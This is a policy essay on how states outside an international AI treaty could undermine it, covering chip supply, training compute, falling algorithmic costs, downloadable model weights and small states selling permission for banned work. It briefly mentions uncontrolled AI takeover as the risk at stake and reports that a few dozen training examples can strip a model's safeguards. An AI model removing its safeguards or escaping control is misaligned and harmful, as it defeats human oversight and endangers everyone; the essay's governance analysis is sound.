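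These numbers are illustrative, as nobody knows the real ones. They are also calculated as if each country's risk were independent of the others'. If several countries copied the same flawed training method, their projects would tend to fail together, and the total risk would be closer to that of the riskiest country alone. One state's decision to join could also change the risk from the others, for instance if its researchers moved to a country that was still outside.

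Under the formula, the total risk is never lower than the risk from the most dangerous state, so the treaty cannot bring the total below that level without reducing that state's risk. Small risks still add up. If 190 states each had a 0.1% chance, the total would be about 17% a year, nearly as much as from the one very dangerous state. Although a treaty could ignore a small country with no prospect of building dangerous AI, it could not ignore 190 countries that each had a slight one.

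### What the treaty is for

All this assumes a treaty, such as a ban on superintelligence, that is meant to prevent a single disaster. If the danger is an AI that pursues its own objectives outside anyone's control, the parties gain little from their restraint once someone else has built one.

Common safety testing can be useful even if some countries stay out, because those that agree on tests and share the results can make their own models safer. The Singapore Consensus compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. If most countries adopted one, it would still be useful to them even if a few refused. Partial participation offers less protection if the tests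 are meant to keep a catastrophic model from ever being released, since that model may be one that was not tested.

For limits on military AI, it matters which states stay outside. The Korea Times notes that in November 2024 the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Peru's absence from that understanding makes no difference, because Peru has no nuclear weapons. Pakistan does have them, so its absence leaves a real danger, but the United States and China have still reduced the danger from their own arsenals. With battlefield weapons, a government mainly worries about the countries it might have to fight, so rivals can gain from an agreement among themselves.

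Biological weapons are an exception because an engineered disease could spread from one country to all the others, much as smallpox did. This risk applies to even the lowest of the four levels of agreement with China that Amodei suggests. According to The New Indian Express, they range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The argument that one state outside can defeat a treaty is weakest for consumer rules. The Brussels Times complains that the EU regulates AI products it does not make, and only for its own use. Such rules do little to control frontier AI, but they can protect consumers, because a company that wants French customers has to follow the rules in France whatever Vietnam decides. The newspaper also warns that customs hardly stop digital goods, so people in France could still reach risky services from abroad. Those who use regulated services would still be protected.

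### Trouble from states that build nothing dangerous

MIRI's researchers list several ways in which states outside a ban could weaken it without building superintelligence themselves. One is by adding to the cost of monitoring, since the parties would have to watch even countries that turned out to be harmless. Early on, there would be many countries to watch and few to share the expense. The burden would be greatest for small countries, because the cost is large relative to their economies and they start with smaller intelligence services. Each country that stays out therefore makes joining a little less attractive to other countries.

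States outside the treaty could also help parties cheat. A government might secretly move forbidden research to one of these states, where inspectors could not go. Barnett and Scher note that many leading American AI companies already use foreign subsidiaries and contractors to get around regulations and taxes, so the methods are familiar. Even the suspicion of such cheating could damage trust among the parties.

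Researchers can also move to a country outside the treaty. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, and MIRI expects that even a handful of them could disproportionately boost that country's AI programme. Better algorithms and chips would also reduce the hardware a dangerous project needs, although MIRI thinks a state with little compute would take many years to cancel out the treaty parties' advantage this way.

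Firms outside the treaty could also spend less on safety and undercut firms inside it, which would give companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby against joining. Companies already outside would have an even stronger reason to stay there, because they would keep the profits from pushing closer to superintelligence while everyone would share the harm from a disaster.

Finally, an outsider's actions might lead parties to leave. MIRI expects parties to try sabotage first if they discover that another state is racing to build superintelligence. A party that had its own chips and doubted the sabotage would work might leave the treaty and race as well.

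Finke's proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) accounts for this possibility. He imagines a treaty that includes China and the NATO countries, and an outsider that was once far behind but now has enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw, in rare cases, because of a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of taking the lead would likely qualify as such a change.

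He would also let parties withdraw at four months' notice so that they could stay ahead of the newcomer. That is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The treaty could start to unravel while the outsider was still building a large enough data centre, before it had trained anything.

MIRI offers little data for any of these effects. Monitoring does cost money, and firms do lobby against rules that their competitors escape, but it is much harder to guess how many researchers would move to a country under pressure from both Washington and Beijing. Still, if even some of these effects are real, the number of members matters somewhat. In the earlier example, adding the ten low-risk states reduced the direct risk by less than a percentage point, but it could also make the treaty cheaper to run and harder to cheat on.

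### Whether only the United States and China matter

Others think the concern about small outsiders is mostly a distraction. Roussel and colleagues model only two states because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic's conditions for a pause require both the United States and China, and Goldstein thinks a global pause can't be achieved without Beijing. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, advised the two governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but not to expect a treaty from their talks in September 2026.

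According to figures in The Korea Times, the two countries have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. For now, a ban that either country did not join would leave out the equivalent of the 20% state.

Scher and colleagues think a US–China coalition would suffice, but only if it were concerned enough to bring in the other potential developers or suppress their work. They estimate that if the two countries simply stopped and ignored everyone else, another developer would overtake them in a couple of years.

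A pact between the United States and China that left 190 countries outside would fail as a permanent ban, but it could still delay dangerous AI by a couple of years, which could be very valuable. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making AI safe.

### Whether partial restraint is worse than none

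MIRI also argues that when only some countries adopt a treaty, the most responsible ones slow down while the reckless ones carry on, which raises the odds of an AI takeover or a war. On this view, an incomplete treaty could be worse than no treaty.

Anthropic has changed its safety policy because of a similar worry about companies. It used to commit to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet. In June 2026 it argued that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it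 only let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development to assess risk*, 2026). This argument also serves the interests of a company that would prefer not to stop.

Partial restraint backfires only if it adds more risk from the remaining developers than it removes. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless one has a 20% chance. Under the risk formula, their combined risk is 24%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 20%. Stopping makes things worse only if it raises the reckless developer's risk above 24%.

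This could happen if customers, investors and researchers moved to the reckless developer, or if the careful one would otherwise have finished first and used its lead to protect everybody. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related effect within an industry, where one company develops general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular field. In the model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the second company can reduce overall safety, because the first can then cut its safety spending. States outside a treaty might similarly leave safety work to the parties, but the comparison is loose because the model covers only weak rules and companies that work on the same product.

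Restraint could also make the reckless developer safer. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. Barnett and Scher write that a halt in the United States would be a costly signal that it took the danger seriously, which might make an international agreement more likely.

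*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to both sides. Players in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A leading country that slowed down might therefore reduce the pressure on a rival to develop AI unsafely. But if the rival then overtook it, the country that had slowed down would face the same pressure.

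Whether an outside state can defeat a treaty therefore depends largely on how far ahead the careful countries are when they slow down. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a long pause by the United States alone would probably let China take the lead. If the United States and China paused together, they would have more time before a third country caught up. How much more would depend on how quickly that country could get the chips, power and people it lacked.

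## What a state outside would need to build frontier AI

A state building frontier AI outside a treaty would need specialised chips, electricity, money and researchers. Chips are the hardest of these to get. The state could save a lot of work by starting from a model somebody else had already trained.

### Where the chips are

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch calculated these shares from customs records and production data. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures, which Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* repeats.

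That leaves about 18% for all other countries, compared with about 10% in the shares that The Korea Times reported, which match an earlier Epoch count of large chip clusters. The two counts measure different things, so the difference is not a trend, but third countries do have more computing power than the older numbers suggest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022, so 18% would be about three million.

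Those three million are spread very unevenly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which companies rent out computing. They found regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had regions that offered GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. The United States and China had 49 GPU regions between them, and the rest of the world had 52. Counting regions makes the rest of the world look stronger than it is, because a region may hold a few hundred chips or many thousands.

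The set of countries with large AI data centres has changed since 2024 and will change more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists planned sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Together they would draw almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 it projects for all of Europe by 2031, though some may never be finished.

A state can have chips on its territory without being able to use them. *Geopolitics of AI* also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many large clusters remotely. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gets access to 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. A government could seize the chips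 on its soil, but it would have to run them without the owner's engineers or spare parts.

### Who makes them

An outsider that could not buy chips would find it almost impossible to make them. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes this supply chain as increasingly strained even for the companies at its centre.

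China has tried harder than any other country to escape this dependence. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China cannot yet replace the foreign suppliers, so smaller states such as Belarus or Venezuela could not either.

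The position would be very different if one of the chip suppliers stayed outside. Taiwan is an awkward case because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might need a special arrangement to join a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that, with the suppliers inside, the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and would rather track chips than search for secret data centres (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

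### How many chips a training run takes

An H100 can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that an H100 achieves 40% of that rate, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is 1.25 × 10^22 a year. The length of a training run in years is the total number of operations it needs, divided by the number of chips and by this yearly rate.

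| Operations needed | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 500 years | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |

For comparison, leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 does roughly three times the work of an A100, so this equals about 8,000 H100s for the same period, or a little under 3 × 10^25 operations.

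Ten thousand H100s are about 0.06% of the world's AI compute, and smugglers have already gotten far more than that past export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total.

The table gives a minimum. Developers also need chips for experiments and failed runs, and more chips to run the finished model. Clusters break down, and splitting a job among thousands of chips takes skill. The chips need not all be in one place, however. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, which would be harder to notice.

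### Power, money and people

According to NDTV, a frontier cluster of 200,000 chips can cost more than $7 billion and draw 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 homes use. At the same rate of about $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 chips would cost $350 million and draw 15 megawatts, which a small power station can supply. Dozens of governments could afford this, but they would need a supplier willing to sell them the chips.

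Keeping up with the leading companies would be very expensive. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with about $102 billion for China's four largest. An outsider would have to hope it could reach a dangerous level of capability without matching the leaders' budgets.

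The evidence on researchers is thin. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on The Economist, reports that the United States and China lead the world by a wide margin in top AI researchers. Nobody has a good estimate of how many researchers a frontier project needs. Researchers also learn much of what they know about running a large project by doing it, and few people outside the leading companies have run one.

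Rich countries with capable researchers have still not reached the frontier. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found no developer in any of the twenty that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's law calls a model "frontier". France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere came closest, but outside estimates put both below the threshold. In a chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

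So the $350 million cluster probably makes the task look easier than it is. France could have paid for one years ago.

### How fast the requirement falls

The amount of compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling because developers find better training methods and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined many tests into one scale to compare models from different years, and estimated that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute requirement falls a hundredfold in about 2.6 years, so a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take 10^24. Instead of 10,000 chips for ten months, a state would need 1,000 chips for a month, and the chips would cost about $35 million at the prices above. With 16 chips, which fit in two servers, training would take about five years.

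The compute needed to train a frontier model appears to have fallen a long way already, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. These include some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

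This changes what Schwab and colleagues' finding means. If most of the year's Claude models also fall below 10^26, Mistral and Cohere trail Anthropic partly because they lack its methods and data, not only because their training runs are too small. A state outside a treaty would lack those methods and data too.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He supposes that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 operations. His figures are guesses, but his point is a fair warning against treating the typical model as the most dangerous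 one.

The count can also leave out compute used to train other models. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first and longest stage, made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A small model distilled from a large one therefore also depends on the compute used to train the large one.

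The sixfold rate may also not apply to a small project. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and tested them in very small runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

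Scale may explain part of the gap. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help a great deal in large training runs but little or not at all in small ones. A technique that saves Anthropic three-quarters of its compute might save almost nothing for someone with 16 chips. Patel and Han's experiment also left out companies' secret methods and everything after pre-training, so it probably understates progress at the frontier.

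The rate makes a large difference to how long a treaty has.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |

Progress may even have sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's models have improved at predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital adds that measured gains in what models can do have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

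Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Suppose it took 10^28 operations today. That would occupy a million H100s for almost ten months, and only the United States and China could spare that many chips. If the compute required fell sixfold each year, it would drop to 10^26 operations after 2.6 years, within reach of a country with 10,000 chips, and to 10^24 after a little over five years. If superintelligence took ten thousand times more compute than assumed here, the treaty's parties would have another five years.

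### If the parties stopped

Most of this progress comes from companies that a treaty would restrain, so a halt might slow it for everyone. The best evidence comes from China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six or seven months behind the American frontier and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The estimate is based on the top American developers having roughly 16 times more compute. This should give them a lead of about 13 months, judging by how abilities have grown with compute in the past, and distillation seems to close around half of that gap. According to the article, followers can also buy last year's training data cheaply and copy techniques that others have proved.

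These estimates are rough, and they are for a country with many chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips it uses remotely, which is 280 times the 10,000 in the table. An outsider with fewer chips would depend even more on the leaders, and if Davidson is right about scale, it could not discover or test many of the most valuable improvements by itself.

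Outsiders would keep what they had already learned before a halt. Papers would still be online, researchers could still change jobs, and existing models could still help with the work. McCandlish expects AI to take on more algorithmic research and thinks progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow. An outsider with a good coding model could therefore keep improving its methods while the parties observed the halt. It might also benefit from advances the parties publish. backslashN describes a proposal, Plan A, that would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Publishing these advances becomes less safe as the cluster needed to use them gets smaller.

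If a halt cut the yearly gain from sixfold to twofold, the hundredfold fall would take four years longer. That is a substantial delay, but the fall would still happen.

Chips would also keep spreading unless the parties limited their production. The computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A treaty that banned only large training runs would still let factories produce more chips each year for other uses.

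### Models that anyone can download

Some states could skip much of the training. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of capable models, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify them without asking the developer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. Even so, a state that could not have trained such a model can now run one if it pays for the hardware.

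No treaty can recall these weights, and safety training does not protect them well. According to Gomes, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Gomes favours keeping weights available, with controls in the hardware, because most countries have no other route to AI of their own. Smaller versions of the models run on ordinary servers, but the largest need AI chips. A state with very few chips could not run the thousands of copies that a serious research effort might use.

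A downloaded model gives a country a head start, although, as Gomes also stresses, being able to run someone else's model does not mean being able to train one. Radar Digital describes three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pre-training result. The test set-ups differed, so the exact gaps mean little.

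If reinforcement learning can add this much, an outsider could download a strong base model and use its chips only to improve it. It would still need good training tasks and people who knew how to use them. It is unknown whether anyone could turn a model like Kimi K3 into something dangerous this way, but improving an existing model is cheaper than building one from scratch, and each new release gives outsiders a stronger model to start from.

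### Which states could do it

States fall into three rough classes.

| What the state could do | What it has | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Build frontier AI alone | Experienced developers and a very large stock of chips | United States, China |
| Host a foreign project | Power, sites and money, or existing data centres, but no frontier developer | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia, Brazil |
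| Neither | Few AI chips and no realistic way to power or pay for a large cluster | Most countries without a cloud region |

Even the United States can't build frontier AI entirely alone, since it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips. A country cut off by its suppliers could keep training on the chips it already had, and the United States and China have enough to do so for years.

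France, Canada and South Korea sit between the top two rows. France and Canada have companies that train their own models, and South Korea makes the memory that everyone needs and plans sites of three gigawatts and one gigawatt. Any of them might manage a training run of 10^26 operations if its government pooled the country's chips and researchers in one project. All three are close American allies and unlikely to stay outside a treaty, although nobody has yet asked them to give anything up.

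The potential hosts are more varied. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described Malaysia in early 2025 as on course to have the world's third-largest data centre industry by 2026, and named Indonesia and Singapore among the countries counting on more compute. These hosts depend on chips and engineers from abroad, which foreign governments may be able to withhold, and companies may not want to move there. But a one-gigawatt site could power around 670,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under a week, so a single large host would matter a great deal if a capable developer moved there.

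In the 2024 count, around 150 countries had no public cloud region. A few of them, such as Russia, have private clusters and their own scientists, so the count is a poor measure of their capacity. Most of the others could not build or host a frontier project today, though they could run downloaded models. If the requirement fell to 1,000 chips, few of them would lack the money or electricity to try. They would still need people who knew how to do it, but a government with no researchers of its own could offer a foreign team permission to do work that the treaty parties had banned.

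## Why small and weak states are open to inducements

Whether a government would sell that kind of permission depends partly on why it is outside the treaty in the first place.

### Why states stay outside

Some states stay out of a treaty to free-ride, as a country can when others cut their emissions. Others stay out for their security. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would have barred them from acquiring nuclear weapons.

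Some governments have nothing against a treaty but never get round to joining it. Ratifying takes lawyers to read the text, drafters to write the domestic law and officials to file reports every year afterwards. A justice ministry with a dozen lawyers has to choose which treaties to work on, and in a country with no data centres it won't put one about AI training runs first.

Governments also hold back to get a better deal. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a minimum participation clause, which means that it could take effect only once a stated set of states had ratified it. Kyoto's ratifiers had to include industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the others could not reach 55% without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization,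 and Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November. Such clauses reassure states that they will not be acting alone, but they also give bargaining power to the last state whose ratification is needed.

Finally, a state may stay outside the treaty because somebody pays it to, perhaps a company looking for a site or a government that wants the treaty to fail.

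These motives call for different responses. Lending a lawyer might be enough for the short-staffed ministry, but it would not have changed Pakistan's position.

### What permission costs

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, has a GDP of roughly $60 million. The American company GoDaddy pays it about $10 million a year, a sixth of GDP, for the right to run the registry for its internet suffix, .tv, which is popular with video sites. The five American cloud companies in the Goldman Sachs projection were expected to spend $10 million about every seven minutes in 2026.

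Unlike a web address, an AI model can be dangerous. Suppose a developer offered Tuvalu $10 million a year for permission to train a model that a treaty had banned, and that the model had some chance, p, of destroying everything. A government that cared only about national income would compare a guaranteed $60 million with a (1 − p) chance of $70 million, and would accept any risk up to one in seven. Governments presumably also care about their citizens' lives, so the last column below counts the loss of everything as ten times worse than the loss of income alone.

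| Country | Approximate GDP | Largest risk worth taking for $10 million a year, counting income only | The same, if losing everything is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | $60 million | 14% | 1.6% |
| Marshall Islands | $280 million | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Barbados | $7 billion | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| United States | $31 trillion | 0.00003% | 0.000003% |

Everyone would face the same chance of disaster, but only the host would get the money. Even 1.6% is a large risk for one small government to accept on behalf of eight billion people. Smaller disasters would be even more unequal, since an attack on foreign banks or power grids might hardly affect a country with few of either.

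The table assumes that the government knows how large the risk is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no government would knowingly build something likely to kill its own people, and this applies to Tuvalu as much as to North Korea. The danger is that a company with an interest in doing so tells a government the risk is tiny, and the government has no experts of its own to check the claim.

A buyer also needs fewer people to agree in a small state. Nauru, another Pacific island state, has a parliament of 19 members, so ten votes are a majority. Its governments have sold several things that larger countries would find hard to sell. Nauru dropped Taiwan for China in 2002, went back to Taiwan in 2005 and returned to China in 2024, with aid at stake each time. In 2009 it recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, reportedly for $50 million from Russia. In 2025 Australia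 agreed to pay it A$408 million up front and about A$70 million a year to take in people whom Australia wanted to deport but could not send home. The upfront payment alone is more than one and a half times Nauru's annual GDP.

### Aid for votes

Nauru might have wanted relations with China even without the money, so none of this proves that money changes what governments do. The UN Security Council is a clearer test because ten of its fifteen seats rotate among countries that serve two years and then have to leave.

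Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, tracked American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They compared each country with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between countries that often win seats and those that don't. On average, a country received 59% more American aid while it was on the council. That estimate is only weakly statistically significant, but the pattern behind it is more convincing.

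Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the UN Security Council. Members got essentially no extra American aid in the years with the least coverage, but their aid rose by about 170% in the years with the most. A country campaigns for its seat years ahead and can't know whether a war will break out during its term, so the comparison is close to a natural experiment. The timing is also consistent with the seat causing the increase, since aid went up in the year of the election, stayed up during the term and returned almost to its old level once the country left.

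The sums were small for the United States. A typical member could expect an extra $16 million a year, or $45 million in an important year. Aid from UNICEF, the UN children's fund, whose directors had all been American, also rose by 63% for members in important years. The United States used threats too, and Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the money changed any votes, because nobody can observe how a country would have voted without it. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* goes further by using the council's voting records for 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States rewards friendly governments directly and rewards those that American voters dislike through bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. If so, aid figures alone miss some of the payments.

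The return to the old level matters for an AI treaty because it shows that Washington bought influence for only two years. A state that has been paid once to stay inside a treaty could expect to be paid again.

### Promises about the criminal court

The United States stayed outside the International Criminal Court, which began work in 2002 and can try individuals for war crimes. It then asked other countries to sign agreements never to hand over Americans to the court. Congress barred military aid to members of the court that refused, apart from NATO members and certain other allies, and later barred some economic aid. By May 2005 a hundred countries had signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America*.

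The Caribbean results are mixed evidence that small states can be bought cheaply, even though a hundred signatures for so little money suggests they can. The Congressional Research Service lists eight small members of the court among the region's English-speaking countries. Antigua and Barbuda, Belize, Dominica, Guyana, and Saint Kitts and Nevis signed. Barbados, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago refused and became liable to lose aid. Saint Vincent is about as small and as dependent on outsiders as Antigua, so size does not explain their different choices.

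*Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (Kelley 2007) examines why some states agreed not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, as the United States had asked, while others refused. American power and the threat of sanctions moved some governments, but many of those that refused cited the court's moral value. States with a strong rule of law at home also stressed that they had made a commitment and ought to keep it. If that is right, getting a small state to ratify an AI treaty early does more than add a member, because some governments become harder to sway with inducements once they have joined.

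Small inducements were also enough to secure the signatures because the promise required little of these countries, few of which ever expected to have an American suspect in custody. Their willingness to sign does not show that they would host something dangerous for the same inducements.

The threats hurt the United States too. Before the ban, the twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries it hit received only $4.65 million a year in military training, but that money brought 771 of their officers and officials to the United States. After the ban, those places went empty. Condoleezza Rice, then secretary of state, said that penalising military partners could be "sort of the same as shooting ourselves in the foot". In October 2006 Congress lifted the ban on training, and a month later President Bush waived the economic restrictions for 14 countries.

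### Recruiting for the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission gives every member one vote, including landlocked states and those that have never hunted whales, so recruiting new members is valuable. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Japan wanted to resume it and needed a three-quarters majority to reverse the decision.

Opinio Juris' *Whale Wars* (2005) reports that Japan apparently persuaded Togo, Gambia and Nauru to join the International Whaling Commission, probably by reminding them of its development aid. Britain and Australia were recruiting countries opposed to whaling, including landlocked Austria and Luxembourg. In 2010, Sunday Times reporters posed as agents of a Swiss billionaire who wanted to buy votes against whaling. They filmed officials from six developing countries discussing terms, according to the Associated Press' *Japanese vote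 buying the buzz of whaling meet* (2010).

Japan denied buying votes on whaling. Its delegate Masayuki Komatsu argued that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it (Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations*, 2002). But India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so Saint Vincent received about fifty times as much per person. Very small countries usually get more aid per person, however, so changes over time are better evidence. Japan appears to have increased its aid to countries after they joined the pro-whaling side, and countries that had recently lost American, British or French aid were more likely to join it.

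The effort achieved rather little. In 2006 Japan's side won a symbolic declaration against the ban by 33 votes to 32. It never came near the three-quarters majority needed to lift the ban, and in 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. If a simple majority had been enough, one small country's vote would have decided whether the ban was lifted.

### Nauru and the deep seabed

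With seabed mining, a company needed a small state's permission rather than its vote. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can mine the floor of the open ocean only if a party to the convention sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority then approves its application.

Nauru wanted to sponsor a company but could never have paid for a serious accident, so it prompted a request for the convention's judges to advise on a sponsor's obligations. In 2011 the judges answered that poor sponsors have the same duties of supervision as rich ones. They warned that companies would otherwise seek out "sponsoring States of convenience". A few months later, a company that Nauru sponsored got the right to explore about 75,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, more than 3,500 times Nauru's land area. The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, now owns that company.

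In 2021 Nauru, a country of about 12,000 people, set a deadline for the more than 160 other members of the International Seabed Authority. It invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, after which the Authority would have to consider applications without them. The Authority missed the deadline in July 2023, though no mining followed.

In April 2025 The Metals Company applied to the United States instead. The US has never ratified the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 law lets it license American companies to mine the seabed in international waters. The small state, which was a party to the convention, could hurry the treaty's institutions, but the company needed a large non-party to bypass them.

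Not every small state made Nauru's choice. Tuvalu withdrew its sponsorship of a mining application in 2022, and Palau and Fiji called for a moratorium.

### Flags of convenience

Ship registration is the oldest large market in which states sell permission to operate under their laws. Every merchant ship has to fly a country's flag, and that country's law governs safety and working conditions on board. Owners can choose almost any flag, so registries compete on fees, taxes and rules. At the start of 2024, Liberia had about 17% of the world fleet by carrying capacity, Panama 16% and the Marshall Islands 13%. Few of those ships' owners are based in any of the three countries.

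The flag states need little administration of their own. Private companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries. The Liberian registry kept operating through years of civil war, and UN investigators found in 2001 that some of its income had paid for arms shipments that broke an embargo.

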